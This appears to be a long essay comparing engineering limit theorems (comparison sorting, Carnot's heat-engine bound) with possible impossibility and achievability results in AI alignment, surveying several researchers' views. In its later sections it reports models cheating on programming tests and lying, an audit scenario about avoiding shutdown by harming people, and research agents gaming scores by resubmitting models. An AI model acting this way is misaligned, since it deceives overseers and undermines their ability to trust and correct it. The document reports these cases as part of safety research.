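# Limit theorems in engineering and their possible counterparts in AI alignment

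## What a limit theorem is and how one can help an engineer

A limit theorem is a proof that no design within a stated class can do better than a stated amount. Examples include Carnot's bound on the efficiency of heat engines and Shannon's bound on the rate at which a noisy channel can carry information. (In probability theory, "limit theorem" means something different and refers to results such as the central limit theorem.) Engineers have worked with such bounds since the nineteenth century. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make artificial intelligence systems do what people want, would like to know whether their problems have similar bounds and whether such bounds would be useful.

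A complete limit theorem has two parts. The converse is the proof that no design in the class can beat the bound. Achievability is the proof that some design in the class can reach it or come arbitrarily close. The gap is the difference between the performance of existing designs and the bound.

Proving achievability takes only one working design, but a converse has to cover every possible design, including those nobody has thought of yet. That requires first defining what counts as a design. Lynch (1989), in *A Hundred Impossibility Proofs for Distributed Computing*, describes how much work this can be. In 1976, Armin Cremers and Tom Hibbard were studying two programs that share a single memory cell and must never use some resource at the same time. Their best solution that gave each program a fair turn needed a cell with three possible values, and they wanted to prove that two were too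 few. Earlier papers on this kind of problem had described fairly loosely what their algorithms achieved, but Cremers and Hibbard had to define success exactly and also define which programs and memories they would allow.

A converse is stronger when it covers a wider class of designs. *Permissionless Consensus* (2023), a paper on agreement among computers in networks that anyone may join, allows designers unlimited computation and even helper devices that nobody knows how to build. A limit that holds even with these resources also holds for ordinary machines. For achievability, by contrast, a designer should assume as little as possible.

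### Sorting by comparison

How many weighings on a balance does it take to sort n objects of different weights from lightest to heaviest? The class of designs contains every procedure that learns about the objects only by comparing them two at a time.

The converse is a counting argument. The objects can stand in n! different orders (n × (n−1) × … × 1). Each weighing has two possible outcomes, so c weighings can produce at most 2^c different records. If 2^c is smaller than n!, two different orders must produce the same record. The procedure then does the same thing in both cases and gets at least one of them wrong. So 2^c must be at least n!, which means that c must be at least log₂(n!), rounded up. (Lynch finds a close relative of this step under every proof in her collection: a computer that sees the same thing in two situations behaves the same way in both.)

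Five objects have 120 orders. Six weighings give only 64 records and seven give 128, so the bound is 7.

Can anyone do it in 7? The obvious method, which takes the objects one by one and finds each one's place by repeated halving, can need 8. Lester Ford and Selmer Johnson published a better one in 1959, now known as merge insertion. For five objects it goes like this:

- Weigh A against B and C against D. Say B and D are the heavier ones. Weigh B against D, and say D is heavier. After three weighings A, B, D form a chain in order of weight, and C is lighter than D.
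- Put E into the chain. Weigh it against B, the middle, and then against A or D. That makes five.
- Put C in. It belongs somewhere below D, where there are at most three objects (A, B and perhaps E). Starting from the middle, two weighings are enough. That makes seven.

The order of the last two steps matters. If C is placed first, E must be inserted into a chain of four objects, which may take three weighings, for a total of 8. *QuickXsort* (2018) describes the general method, which inserts the leftover objects in blocks, in an order that avoids such extra weighings.

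So for five objects, the best procedure matches the counting bound. Twelve objects have 479,001,600 possible orders. Since 28 weighings give about 268 million records and 29 give about 537 million, the counting bound is 29, but merge insertion takes 30. In the 1960s Mark Wells showed by exhaustive computer search that no procedure manages 29, as Stober and Weiß (2022) recount in *Lower Bounds for Sorting 16, 17, and 18 Elements*. To finish in 29, a procedure would have to split the remaining orders nearly in half at almost every weighing. In any procedure, some sequence of outcomes leaves more orders than the remaining weighings can tell apart.

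So the bound of 29 is true, but no sorting method can reach it. Stober and Weiß found the same for 16, 17 and 18 objects, which need 46, 50 and 54 comparisons, in each case one more than the counting bound. Donald Knuth, the standard authority on sorting, had conjectured that 45 comparisons would be enough for 16 objects.

A method that doesn't rely on comparisons can also get around the bound. Any procedure that sorts a thousand exam papers, numbered 000 to 999, only by comparing them needs at least 8,530 comparisons in the worst case. A clerk can instead deal them into ten piles by last digit, stack the piles in order, and repeat with the middle digit and then the first. This sorts the papers by reading 3,000 digits, without comparing any papers. It doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers only sorting by comparison. The bound would apply to wines that a taster could only rank in pairs,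 since they would have no digits to read.

### Five uses of a bound

A bound can help engineers in at least five ways, though Lynch admits that impossibility results don't look very useful at first, since they don't let computers do anything new.

An engineer can learn from a bound which quantity matters. With the counting argument, they can judge a half-finished sort by the number of orders still possible rather than by how tidy it looks. A good comparison nearly halves that number. Stober and Weiß's search program uses it to discard any half-sorted arrangement with more possible orders than the remaining comparisons can separate.

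A limit theorem also gives engineers a ceiling on performance to measure progress against. Mergesort uses roughly n/2 more comparisons than the counting bound. For a thousand items, that is about 500 on top of 8,530, so a better method could save at most 6 percent. The ceiling is only useful if it is reasonably low. In *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation*, Markov (2014) reports that bounds from basic physics left room for another 150 to 600 years of Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, when the industry expected 10 to 20. Markov notes that a chip designer could ignore such a bound.

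The most obvious use of a limit theorem is to learn what to stop trying. Since Wells's proof, nobody needs to look for a way to sort 12 items in 29 comparisons. A much bigger search ended in November 2026. Multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers by the schoolbook method takes about n³ steps, and researchers had been lowering the exponent since the late 1960s. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that it would end at 2. OpenAI proved in October that 9/4 is achievable, and in November that nothing lower is. Lynch observes, however, that systems developers often carry on after an impossibility proof because their goals are flexible, and a system that works with high enough probability may be all they need. The theorem then helps them be clearer about what they are claiming.

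A limit theorem can show that better designs exist, but only if it includes an achievability result. A gap between the best known design and the bound is not enough. For example, a method that sorts five objects in 8 comparisons can be improved to match the bound of 7, but no method can sort every list of twelve objects in fewer than 30, even though the bound is 29. The counting argument that gives both bounds is not enough to tell these cases apart. The gap can also be very large. *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) discusses the permanent, a number computed from an n-by-n table. A converse from November 2026 shows that the work must grow faster than any fixed power of n, while the best known method takes about 2^n steps. Someone might still prove a stronger lower bound or find a faster method. For the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, the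 limit is known. Engineers had used circuits with about N log N gates since the 1960s, and OpenAI proved that about N√(log N) linear gates are necessary and sufficient. Better circuits therefore exist, although they may not be worth building.

Finally, a bound can show which assumption to drop. The exam clerk dropped the "only comparisons" assumption. Markov gives an example from chipmaking. Light of a given wavelength cannot focus to an arbitrarily small spot, and by the standard formula the 193-nanometre lasers used to make chips should not have been able to print features of 65 nanometres. The formula assumed that the stencil looks like the picture it prints. Chipmakers later used the same lasers for the 45- to 22-nanometre generations, partly by distorting the stencil so that the blurred image came out right. Markov writes of a limit in general that "understanding its assumptions is a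 key to circumventing it". *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a thesis on trustworthy AI, goes further and treats every impossibility result as a design specification, with a boundary, a penalty for crossing it and a rule for the designer. The thesis offers this as a way to organise its sixteen results and does not claim to have established it as a general principle.

### How much a given bound rules out

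The sorting bound is a worst-case result, meaning that it concerns the hardest order the items could be in. For sorting, the worst case is close to the typical case. Merge insertion needs seven weighings for 112 of the 120 orders of five objects, and six for the other 8. For some other problems, the worst case is far harder than the typical one. The simplex algorithm, widely used for planning problems such as scheduling and shipping, takes exponential time on a few inputs. Markov notes that minute changes to those inputs remove the difficulty, so an engineer would be wrong to give up on simplex because of its worst case.

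Some limit theorems apply to typical cases. In 2009 Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed a conjecture which implies that, on most inputs, a quantum computer can't answer a yes-or-no question with vastly fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. Aaronson (2026) reports in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that an AI system proved it in November 2026. A result like this has to define "most inputs", and the engineer has to check that real inputs fit that definition.

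Bounds also differ in what they are derived from. The sorting bound follows from counting alone, while physical bounds such as Carnot's depend on laws of nature. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, Lloyd derives limits on computers from the speed of light, the quantum scale and the gravitational constant, and warns that there is no guarantee anyone will ever reach these limits.

Many limits in computer science rest on mathematical statements that experts believe but have not proved. The best known is P ≠ NP. Checking a completed Sudoku takes seconds, while solving one can take an hour. P ≠ NP is roughly the claim that for some problems this difference is unavoidable. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reports that most computer scientists believe it, but it was still unproved in late November 2026. Encryption depends on narrower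 assumptions that particular problems are hard, and these assumptions can be false. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses that had always existed in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that days earlier Anthropic had published an unrelated result that slightly weakens the mathematics behind two newer encryption standards but poses no practical risk for now.

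Assumptions can also become theorems. For years, researchers used the Unique Games Conjecture to derive limits on approximate solutions to optimisation problems. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) describes a proof of the conjecture that OpenAI released in October 2026. Those limits now depend only on the assumption that P ≠ NP.

### The alignment problem

Developers train a modern AI system by adjusting billions of internal numbers until its outputs score well on examples and ratings. Nobody writes down the goals that result or can reliably read them off the numbers. A system may score well by doing what its developers intended, or by doing something else that earns the same scores. Alignment researchers try to make systems do what was intended, which gets harder as systems take on work that people cannot easily check. Much of their research falls under specification, oversight and verification.

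Specification is conveying to a system what people want from it. For example, a family might ask a new gardener to keep the garden tidy and come home to find the herb bed cleared. The gardener followed the instruction but removed the herbs because the family hadn't thought to say they wanted to keep them.

In oversight, people, or weaker AI systems they trust, judge what an AI system does during training or use. An everyday analogy is a car owner who knows nothing about gearboxes and has to decide whether to believe a mechanic who says the car needs a new one.

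Verification means establishing that a finished system has a stated safety property. For example, before a building opens, a lift inspector has to establish that the lift will not fall with any permitted load on any day, after trying only a few loads on one day.

The survey *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) argues that limits are worth looking for even when nobody knows what a solution would look like, because they narrow the search and help manage risk. But a limit theorem needs an exact problem statement, and Lynch warns that it is easy to make the requirement too strong or too weak. If it is too strong, the impossibility is trivial. For example, no AI system can avoid every action that someone would object to. If it is too weak, a trivial design meets it, as a machine that is switched off meets the requirement to do no harm.

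## Three views of what such theorems could do for alignment

People who have thought about limits on alignment disagree about how such theorems would be useful. Some want researchers to look for them now and use them to choose training methods. Others believe existing theorems show that nobody can guarantee alignment, and so oppose building systems much more capable than people. Many researchers at AI companies expect to achieve alignment by building systems, measuring their behavior and fixing problems, whatever the theorems turn out to be. Most of the people discussed below accept some of their opponents' points.

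### Theory should lead

Geoffrey Irving worked on alignment at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and was later chief scientist of the UK government's AI Security Institute. In a 2026 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, he argued that experiments on today's models can miss what changes when AI systems become better than people at most things. All the evidence that current methods work comes from training models that are worse than people in many respects, so someone could usually tell a good answer from a bad one. Once nobody can follow what a system is doing, the same methods might fail, and the earlier experiments would not have shown it.

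Irving gives the example of a program that learns the board game Go by training only against one opponent of fixed strength. It learns moves that beat that opponent, then loses badly to a strong player. A person who scores an AI system's answers is in the same position as the fixed opponent. Another example is Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot from about 2022. Its developers had trained it to answer factual questions without racist remarks, which it did fairly well, but when they also trained it on poetry, it wrote racist poems. Irving accepts that good behaviour may carry over to new tasks more reliably in more capable models, but thinks people shouldn't count on it as much as they do.

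Engineers usually deal with surprises like this by trying again. DeepMind did so with its Go program AlphaGo, after a version that seemed superhuman in self-play lost to a person. Irving thinks trying again works for making systems more capable, because a mistake produces a weak system, which somebody eventually notices and fixes. But a mistake in alignment could produce a powerful system that prevents people from fixing it.

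Irving therefore wants to learn about such systems before they exist, and sees three ways to do so. Companies can train the most advanced model they can and study it. Researchers can design small experiments that reproduce a difficulty they expect later. Or they can write down a mathematical model in which the system is already far more capable than its judge, and work out which training methods still give the right result. Ideally, they would prove that one method fails in such a model and that another succeeds. Companies have a huge number of possible training methods, and could use such proofs to choose which to scale up. For now, there is no theoretical basis for recommending any of them. "None of the methods people are applying definitely work at scale," Irving said. One known obstacle is that a system can win a debate with an argument so complicated that its opponent can't find the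 flaw. As Irving points out, researchers discovered this in experiments with human debaters, and the theory came later.

In June 2026 Irving started a nonprofit called Resolution with researchers from the AI Security Institute and Timaeus, a group that studies how neural networks learn. Resolution plans to have 40 to 80 staff within two years, and it first set out to raise $100 million to $150 million. In July Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation, committed $160 million. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, called this "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet" (Pirate Wires, 2026).

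Resolution hopes to prove what it calls asymptotic guarantees. These are achievability results, which show that a training method can reduce the chance of unsafe behaviour to a tolerable level if developers use enough data and training time. Theorists have such guarantees for some simpler learning algorithms but not for neural networks. Resolution plans to make assumptions about the training process, prove a guarantee from them, and then bring real training as close to the assumptions as it can, rather than prove a guarantee for neural networks themselves. Its founders admit that the assumptions may not strictly hold. If they didn't, the founders couldn't use the theorem to work out how much of the guarantee was left, and would have to find out by experiment.

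Resolution is also looking for obstacles. Irving notes that some of the most famous results in complexity theory are proofs that certain techniques can't settle whether P equals NP, and wants alignment researchers to value such results as highly as complexity theorists do. Finding only obstacles would be an argument for slowing down. Irving also expects AI research assistants to help theory more than experiments, because a computer can check a proof. It can't check whether the proof is about the right thing, though, and Resolution's founders suspect that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics.

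The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) is another new nonprofit with similar aims. Its founders are the cryptographers Shafi Goldwasser, who shared the Turing Award, and Vinod Vaikuntanathan, along with Adam Tauman Kalai, who left OpenAI's safety staff to start it. They argue that testing can find failures but can't show that an important class of failures is absent. They want to define safety properties in advance and design systems that provably have them. They would treat an impossibility result as a sign that they had to restate the problem.

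RESI's precedent is cryptography. People used to invent codes, see them broken and patch them. Then researchers defined security precisely. Under one definition, a code is secure if an eavesdropper who sees the coded message can do no better than guess which of two messages it hides. Researchers could then build codes and prove that they met such a definition, assuming that certain mathematical problems are hard.

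Cryptography is a good example of theory leading practice, but recent events have made it less reassuring. The December announcement by Anthropic and OpenAI casts doubt on RESI's statement that the inventions of that period have withstood decades of attack. In October, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* had announced that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. Computer scientists had derived many limits from this unproved assumption about how long certain puzzles must take to solve. Also in October, The Information's *OpenAI’s Math Breakthroughs Rattle Cryptography Leaders* reported that leading cryptographers were worried about what AI would find next. A safety guarantee for AI that rested on similar assumptions could fail in the same way, and a highly capable AI system might be the first to discover the flaw.

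Irving and RESI mostly hope for methods that work. Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist who has proved lower bounds on how much communication alignment requires, wants converses for a separate reason, which is that nobody knows how hard alignment is. Nayebi borrows Irving's picture of two worlds we might live in, "Basinland" and "Adversaria". Roughly, in Basinland a system that starts close to good behaviour tends to settle into it, while in Adversaria every remaining error gets exploited. Lower bounds could help show which is closer to the truth.

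Nayebi also thinks that lower bounds apply to real systems more reliably than most theory does. Theorists usually make convenient assumptions to prove that something can be done, and the proof becomes irrelevant if the assumptions turn out to be false. For a lower bound, convenient assumptions are harmless. If alignment is hard even for perfectly rational agents with unlimited computing power, it will be hard for real agents too. This reasoning is sound as long as real developers need everything that the theorem requires. But Nayebi advises developers to aim for a few values that almost everyone accepts rather than all human values, starting with letting people correct the system and switch it off.

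### No guarantee is possible, so nobody should build it

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville and a co-author of the survey *Impossibility Results in AI*, argues that nobody has shown that people could control a system much more intelligent than themselves, and that the known impossibility results suggest they couldn't. He thinks the burden of proof should fall on the builders, as it does on a company that wants to sell a new drug, and that they should build only narrow tools until they can meet it.

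Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen, who write about the limits of control, start from the premise that a controller must detect a system's effects, work out which are harmful and correct them in time. They argue that machinery able to maintain and reproduce itself would affect its surroundings in more ways than any controller could track. Over time, they argue, the parts that lasted would be those that made the environment better for machines, but people need a different environment. Their argument is not yet a limit theorem because they make it mostly in words, without defining a class of designs or stating an amount.

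*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) brings together many actual theorems. It starts with the difficulty of fixing a target, since people disagree about values and change their minds, and AI systems may themselves change the values that people judge them by. Even if everyone agreed on a target and kept to it, no program could decide in every case whether an AI system of the most general kinds meets it, and for simpler networks the question is still too hard to answer efficiently in general. Other theorems show that some harmful requests will get past any efficient filter, and that training towards an imperfect measure of what people want can make the real outcome worse. Even if these problems were overcome, aligned systems could do harm together. In one experiment that Großmann cites, organisations of several AI agents met their business goals better than single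 agents did but scored worse on ethics.

Großmann acknowledges that the results on verification are worst-case results and that developers may succeed in restricted settings, but argues that a general guarantee has to cover the rare and difficult cases too. That is true, but it matters only to someone who claims to have a general guarantee. A company could answer that it needs only a low failure rate, and that no engineer gets more than that. Großmann's best reply is that a system that fails once in ten million uses and handles a billion requests a day will fail a hundred times a day. If one of those failures can copy itself or spread to other systems, even that rate may be too high.

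None of this leads directly to a ban. Großmann instead recommends treating safety as permanent work, like public health, with monitoring, clear responsibility and institutions that can recover from harm. Großmann also criticises the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt AI development "until such a time as the alignment problem has been solved", for assuming that the problem can be solved.

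MIRI's own argument doesn't depend on impossibility. *The Problem* (2024) predicts an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade, because nobody yet understands how to do it safely. Someone might learn how, and a halt based on this argument could then end, whereas one based on Yampolskiy's might be permanent. To get from the theorems to "do not build", a reader also has to believe that a single failure could be catastrophic and that the benefits don't justify the risk, neither of which complexity theory addresses.

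People can also use the same theorem for opposite purposes. Großmann cites a result about filters, which Goldwasser co-authored, as a reason to stop relying on alignment. RESI treats such a result as a reason to design something other than a filter.

### Practice will lead

Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic who previously worked at OpenAI, has argued for years that experiments will solve the alignment problem. In an early talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, he proposed building prototypes of the various ideas for overseeing capable systems and testing how well they work. In 2023 he told 80,000 Hours that researchers finally had an approach they could iterate on. One of his reasons for optimism was that judging work is easier than producing it for many tasks, including alignment research. The P ≠ NP conjecture is a similar claim about puzzles like Sudoku, but nobody has proved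 anything of the kind about research.

Leike's *Alignment is not solved* (2026) reports that early in 2025, models trained by trial and error on a large scale were cheating on programming tests and lying, which made Leike nervous enough to write a memo to colleagues. Anthropic measures such behaviour with an auditing agent, which puts a model in a tempting situation, such as an imminent shutdown that it could avoid by harming people. Another model judges what happened. By this measure, Anthropic's models improved a great deal between May and November 2025, and much of the improvement came from simple fixes. For one kind of misbehaviour, the team wrote example answers, practice problems and data for the model that scores answers, and the rate fell to essentially zero.

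No theorem predicted that these fixes would work. Leike also has a reason to think that theorems about superhuman systems won't affect the next step. In Leike's view, researchers only have to build a system that they can trust and that is about as good as they are at alignment research. That system can then take over the work of aligning a superintelligence. Researchers will be able to understand what it produces because alignment research is their own field. A theorem about judges far weaker than the system they judge wouldn't apply to that step, but it might apply to later ones, when the automated researchers have to oversee something more capable than themselves.

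The best evidence so far that AI systems can do some of this research came in August 2026. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave AI agents ten known problems to reduce, including deception, flattery and making claims that a source doesn't support. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on small open models. Each attempt used about half an hour of training on a single chip. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model or use test data. Three to five tests measured each problem, and a method scored zero if it failed to improve on even one of them.

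On all ten problems, the top-scoring method also improved results on a test the agents never saw. The selected methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the problems. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the agents, because the people had up to eight hours to write a proposal and couldn't revise it after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts.

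A separate trial came closer to Leike's plan. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of a slightly more capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, its roughly 2,400 examples had raised that version's score on an audit of the ten problems to 65%. The released Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

All ten problems already had tests, however, and Chen and colleagues warn that the results may not extend to research that people find hard to judge. When the agents optimised for a single test, the improvement didn't carry over to others. They also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. None of the reported methods came from cheating, but these agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

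Leike's post calls present work alignment "on easy mode", because people can still read what the models write, and describes the superhuman case as unsolved. Leike's team spent much of 2025 on tasks without clear right answers and made little progress. Leike expects a gradual transition, with time to adjust the safeguards at each stage, while Irving expects a break somewhere around human level. If the transition is gradual, iteration may be enough, and limit theorems would be mainly of academic interest.

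Others on this side doubt that anyone will ever prove the theorems. The essay *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* observes that "basically all deep learning progress has been empirical", often the product of crude tricks and intuition, and expects the same of alignment. Another argument is that neural networks are too irregular for sharp theorems of either kind. Nobody designed the billions of numbers in a network to be easy to reason about, which is why attempts to prove a large network safe have made no progress. Proving that no training method could make one safe ought to be just as hard, because the proof would have to cover all the strange things that networks can do. On this argument, comparing an alignment plan to a perpetual motion machine is unjustified, because alignment has no law nearly as well supported as the laws of thermodynamics, which physicists have tested for well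 over a century.

### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement comes down to four questions, and evidence could help with all of them.

Irving and RESI's founders expect theory to save time, and the history of engineering can show whether it has done so before. If engineers changed their designs because of a bound and got results sooner than they would have by trial and error, that would support Irving and the founders. The record would support Leike if engineers had come close to the bound before they learned of it. Either finding would apply only partly to alignment, because engineers could build a better boiler after one exploded, and Irving fears that alignment won't allow a second attempt.

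*Does alignment have quantities that a theorem could bound?* Carnot's bound depends on temperatures, and Shannon's depends on a measure of noise. Candidates for alignment include the amount of human feedback, the number of questions a judge can ask, and how far training has moved a model from where it started. According to the argument from irregularity, we won't learn much from any such number. Irving answers in the 80,000 Hours interview that physicists can describe a steel beam without describing its atoms, and that a theory of alignment might likewise ignore the details of a network. To settle this, someone would have to measure such a quantity on real systems and use it to predict when a new system will fail. A long series of failed predictions would count against the idea but couldn't rule it out.

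Worst-case results may not describe systems as built. For sorting, the worst case is close to the typical one, but for the simplex algorithm it almost never comes up. Großmann's argument depends on alignment being more like sorting. Researchers could check this by looking for the proofs' hard cases in models that companies train, or by proving theorems about typical cases and testing whether real models fit the definition of "typical". Sorting doesn't push its inputs toward hard cases, but training rewards a system for whatever gets a high score, so it can lead the system to the rare cases where the judge is wrong. Irving's Go program found its opponent's weaknesses in this way.

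*Does any bound come with a method that reaches it?* A converse alone doesn't settle this. For example, a proof that no program can verify every AI system leaves open what share of useful systems a program could verify. The most convincing answer would be a training method with a proof that it comes close to the bound, under assumptions that a real training run meets. Weaker evidence could come from a company choosing a method on the basis of a theorem, over the one that did best in current experiments, and then testing which of the two worked better in more capable models.

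## Heat engines and Carnot's bound

Steam engines had been pumping water out of mines for more than a century before anyone proved a limit on them. In *Reflections on the motive power of heat* (1824), Sadi Carnot, a French army engineer, asked whether people could improve them indefinitely, and whether air or some other vapour would work better than steam. He remarked that engineers hardly understood the theory of their machines and looked for improvements "almost by chance".

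Carnot began by defining a very wide class of designs: every machine that gets motion from heat, whatever its parts or the substance in its cylinders. He argued that all such machines take in heat from something hot and give out heat to something colder. In a steam engine, the hot body is the furnace and the cold body is the condenser, where cold water turns the used steam back into liquid. Without a cold body the heat would be useless, because nothing could condense the steam. Carnot compared heat to a waterfall, whose power depends on how much water falls and how far. For heat, the height of the fall is the difference in temperature.

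### The argument

Water that misses the wheel does no work. In the same way, Carnot reasoned, an engine wastes heat whenever heat passes straight from a hot thing to a colder one without moving anything. The best possible engine would never bring things at different temperatures into contact. He described one, a cylinder of air with a piston, which goes through four steps:

- Hold the cylinder against the hot body and let the air expand. The air takes in heat, stays at the hot body's temperature and pushes the piston out.
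- Remove the hot body and let the air go on expanding. It cools until it is as cold as the cold body.
- Hold the cylinder against the cold body and push the piston in. The air gives up heat and stays at the cold body's temperature.
- Remove the cold body and go on pushing. The compression warms the air until it is as hot as the hot body, and the cycle can start again.

Hot air pushes harder on the piston than cold air, so the first two steps produce more work than the last two use. Each step also works in reverse, and the reversed machine uses work to carry heat from the cold body to the hot one, as a refrigerator does. Heat needs a difference in temperature to flow, but Carnot noted that the difference can be arbitrarily small. This cycle is the achievability half of his theorem.

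Suppose a reversible engine takes 100 units of heat from the hot body and does 16 units of work, and a rival does 20 units of work with the same heat. Carnot would use 16 of the rival's 20 units to run the reversible engine backwards, returning the 100 units of heat to the hot body. Everything would then be as it was at the start, except that 4 units of work would be left over. Repeating this would give unlimited work from nothing. Carnot took that to be impossible, so no engine working between the same two temperatures can do more work than a reversible one with the same heat. It also follows that all reversible engines working between those temperatures are equally efficient, whether they use air, steam or alcohol.

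Carnot wrongly assumed, like most physicists of his time, that heat is a kind of fluid and that an engine passes all of it on, as a water wheel passes on all its water. In the 1840s James Joule showed that friction produces heat, and physicists came to accept that heat and work can turn into each other. An engine that takes in 100 units of heat and does 16 units of work passes on only 84. The 4 units left over in Carnot's argument therefore come from the cold body rather than from nothing, and the total energy stays the same.

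The German physicist Rudolf Clausius repaired the argument in 1850 with a different assumption, that heat never moves from cold to hot without some other change. Suppose the rival does only 16 units of work, taking 80 units of heat from the hot body and passing 64 to the cold one. Those 16 units of work can run the reversible engine backwards, so that it takes 84 units of heat from the cold body and delivers 100 to the hot one. Overall, 20 units of heat have moved from the cold body to the hot one without anyone supplying work, which no one has ever observed. Clausius's assumption is one form of the second law of thermodynamics, from which physicists later derived Landauer's limit on computers. *Reflections of Sadi Carnot* (2025) shows how Clausius later used Carnot's principle to define entropy.

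Carnot had proved that the limit depends only on the two temperatures, but he didn't know how. Clausius and the British physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, supplied the formula in the early 1850s:

efficiency ≤ 1 − Tc/Th

Efficiency here is the fraction of the absorbed heat that the engine turns into work. Th and Tc are the temperatures of the hot and cold bodies in kelvin (degrees Celsius plus 273). Thomson defined this temperature scale with Carnot's theorem in mind. Yamamoto's *Historical Development in the Thought of Thermal Science* (2018) dates both men's mathematical versions of the second law to 1854.

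Carnot's estimate for steam working between 100 °C and 99 °C is within 3 percent of what the formula gives. For a fall from 1,000 °C to 0 °C he could only guess. He calculated that a kilogram of carbon could lift 3,920 tonnes of water by one metre, which is about 30 percent more work than there is energy in the carbon. He called this estimate very rough, and he doubted that the theory of heat he was using was sound. The theorem still held after its original proof failed, but anyone who had used Carnot's figure as a target would have been attempting the impossible.

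### Two engines

An early steam engine with its boiler at 373 K, the boiling point of water, and its condenser at 313 K could turn at most 1 − 313/373, or 16 percent, of its heat into work. Real engines did far worse. Carnot's figures imply that the old pumping engine at Chaillot in Paris turned about 0.7 percent of the heat of its coal into work, and that the best engines he knew of, which drained mines in Cornwall, managed about 6.5 percent. The Cornish engines had hotter boilers, which raised their bound. At 160 °C (433 K), which Carnot gave as about the usual maximum, the bound is 28 percent.

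Carnot drew the practical conclusion without the formula. Burning coal can produce temperatures well over 1,000 °C, but steam engines were using a temperature drop of about 120 degrees. He therefore argued that engineers should take in heat at the highest temperature they could and release it at the lowest. He also dismissed the supposed advantage of alcohol vapour as imaginary.

Steam at high temperatures, though, also has high pressure. In Thomson's 1849 table, steam at 200 °C has fifteen times the pressure of steam at 100 °C, and boilers in Carnot's day often burst at four to six atmospheres. Air has no such fixed link between temperature and pressure. Carnot imagined an engine in which very hot air would do work first and then heat a boiler, so that steam could use the rest of the fall in temperature.

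In a modern combined-cycle power station, GE explains, natural gas burns in one turbine, and the waste heat boils water for a second, steam-driven one. If the gas enters the first turbine at about 1,870 K and the surroundings are at 300 K, Carnot's bound on efficiency is 84 percent. *Efficiency record of combined cycle power plant* (2011) reports that a Siemens plant at Irsching in Bavaria reached 60.75 percent that year. The current record is 64.18 percent, at Keadby 2 in Lincolnshire. Modern Power Systems reports that outside companies verified it in May 2024, after correcting the result to standard conditions. Progress has been slower than GE expected. When the company held the record with 62.22 percent, its power division was forecasting 65 percent by the start of the 2020s, as Modern Power Systems reported at the time.

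Engineers could never close all of that 20-point gap, because the 84 percent assumes that all the heat enters at 1,870 K. In a real turbine, a compressor delivers air at perhaps 750 K and the burning fuel heats it from there. An ideal engine that took in its heat over that whole range would reach about 76 percent. As with sorting twelve objects, the simplest bound is true, but this kind of design cannot reach it.

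### Whether engineers needed the theorem

For about 25 years, hardly anyone knew about Carnot's book. An engineer presented it to the French Academy of Sciences within days of its publication, and a well-known journal printed an enthusiastic review, but Yamamoto finds almost no discussion of it after that. The engineer Émile Clapeyron restated the theory in graphs and equations in 1834, yet ten years later he left it out of his own course on steam engines. Thomson searched all over Paris for the book in the mid-1840s but didn't get a copy until the end of 1848. Clausius still hadn't been able to find one in 1850.

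Meanwhile, steam engines improved a great deal. Nuvolari's *Data for engineering design* describes how this happened in Cornwall, where coal had to come by sea from Wales and was expensive. In 1811 the mine owners began to sponsor a monthly report on the county's pumping engines. It listed each engine's design and its "duty", the weight of water it could raise by one foot with a bushel of coal. Engineers could see which designs were doing best, copy them and try small changes. Investors usually held shares in several mines, so they gained when everyone's engines improved. Patents went out of favour, and Cornwall's share of British steam-engine patents fell from 9.4 percent in the period up to 1812 to 0.9 percent in the decades that followed, when its engines became the best in the world.

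The most important change was to use steam at high pressure and let it expand in the cylinder, which makes use of a larger fall in temperature. Cornish engineers thought of the engine as driven by pressure, so they couldn't have explained the change that way. They kept it because the reports showed that it saved coal.

Engineers got surprisingly close to the bound. In 1824 the best duty Carnot could report was 65 million pounds. In 1845 an engine at the Fowey Consols mine reported 125 million in a trial, and Thomson worked out its efficiency in an 1849 paper that is included in the English edition of Carnot's book. By the later formula, this engine turned about 18 percent of the heat it received into work, and the limit for its boiler and condenser temperatures was 27 percent. Ordinary engines were much worse. Good Cornish ones averaged 55 million, and Thomson estimated that common engines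 elsewhere achieved less than a tenth of what theory allowed. But the best engineers had reached two thirds of a limit they had never heard of, as one would expect from Leike's view of alignment.

The theory people did have was a hindrance. In 1838 G. H. Palmer published a calculation, based on the idea of heat as a fluid, that no steam engine could exceed a duty of 44 million. He concluded that the Cornish figures had to be wrong, since they were "surpassing the limits Nature has assigned steam to perform". The figures were right, but engineers in Lancashire also dismissed them, and Nuvolari thinks the lack of a theoretical explanation was part of the reason. Palmer's limit was false because his model of heat was false. Someone who derived a limit on alignment from a poor model of how AI systems learn could make the same mistake, and might talk others out of a method that works.

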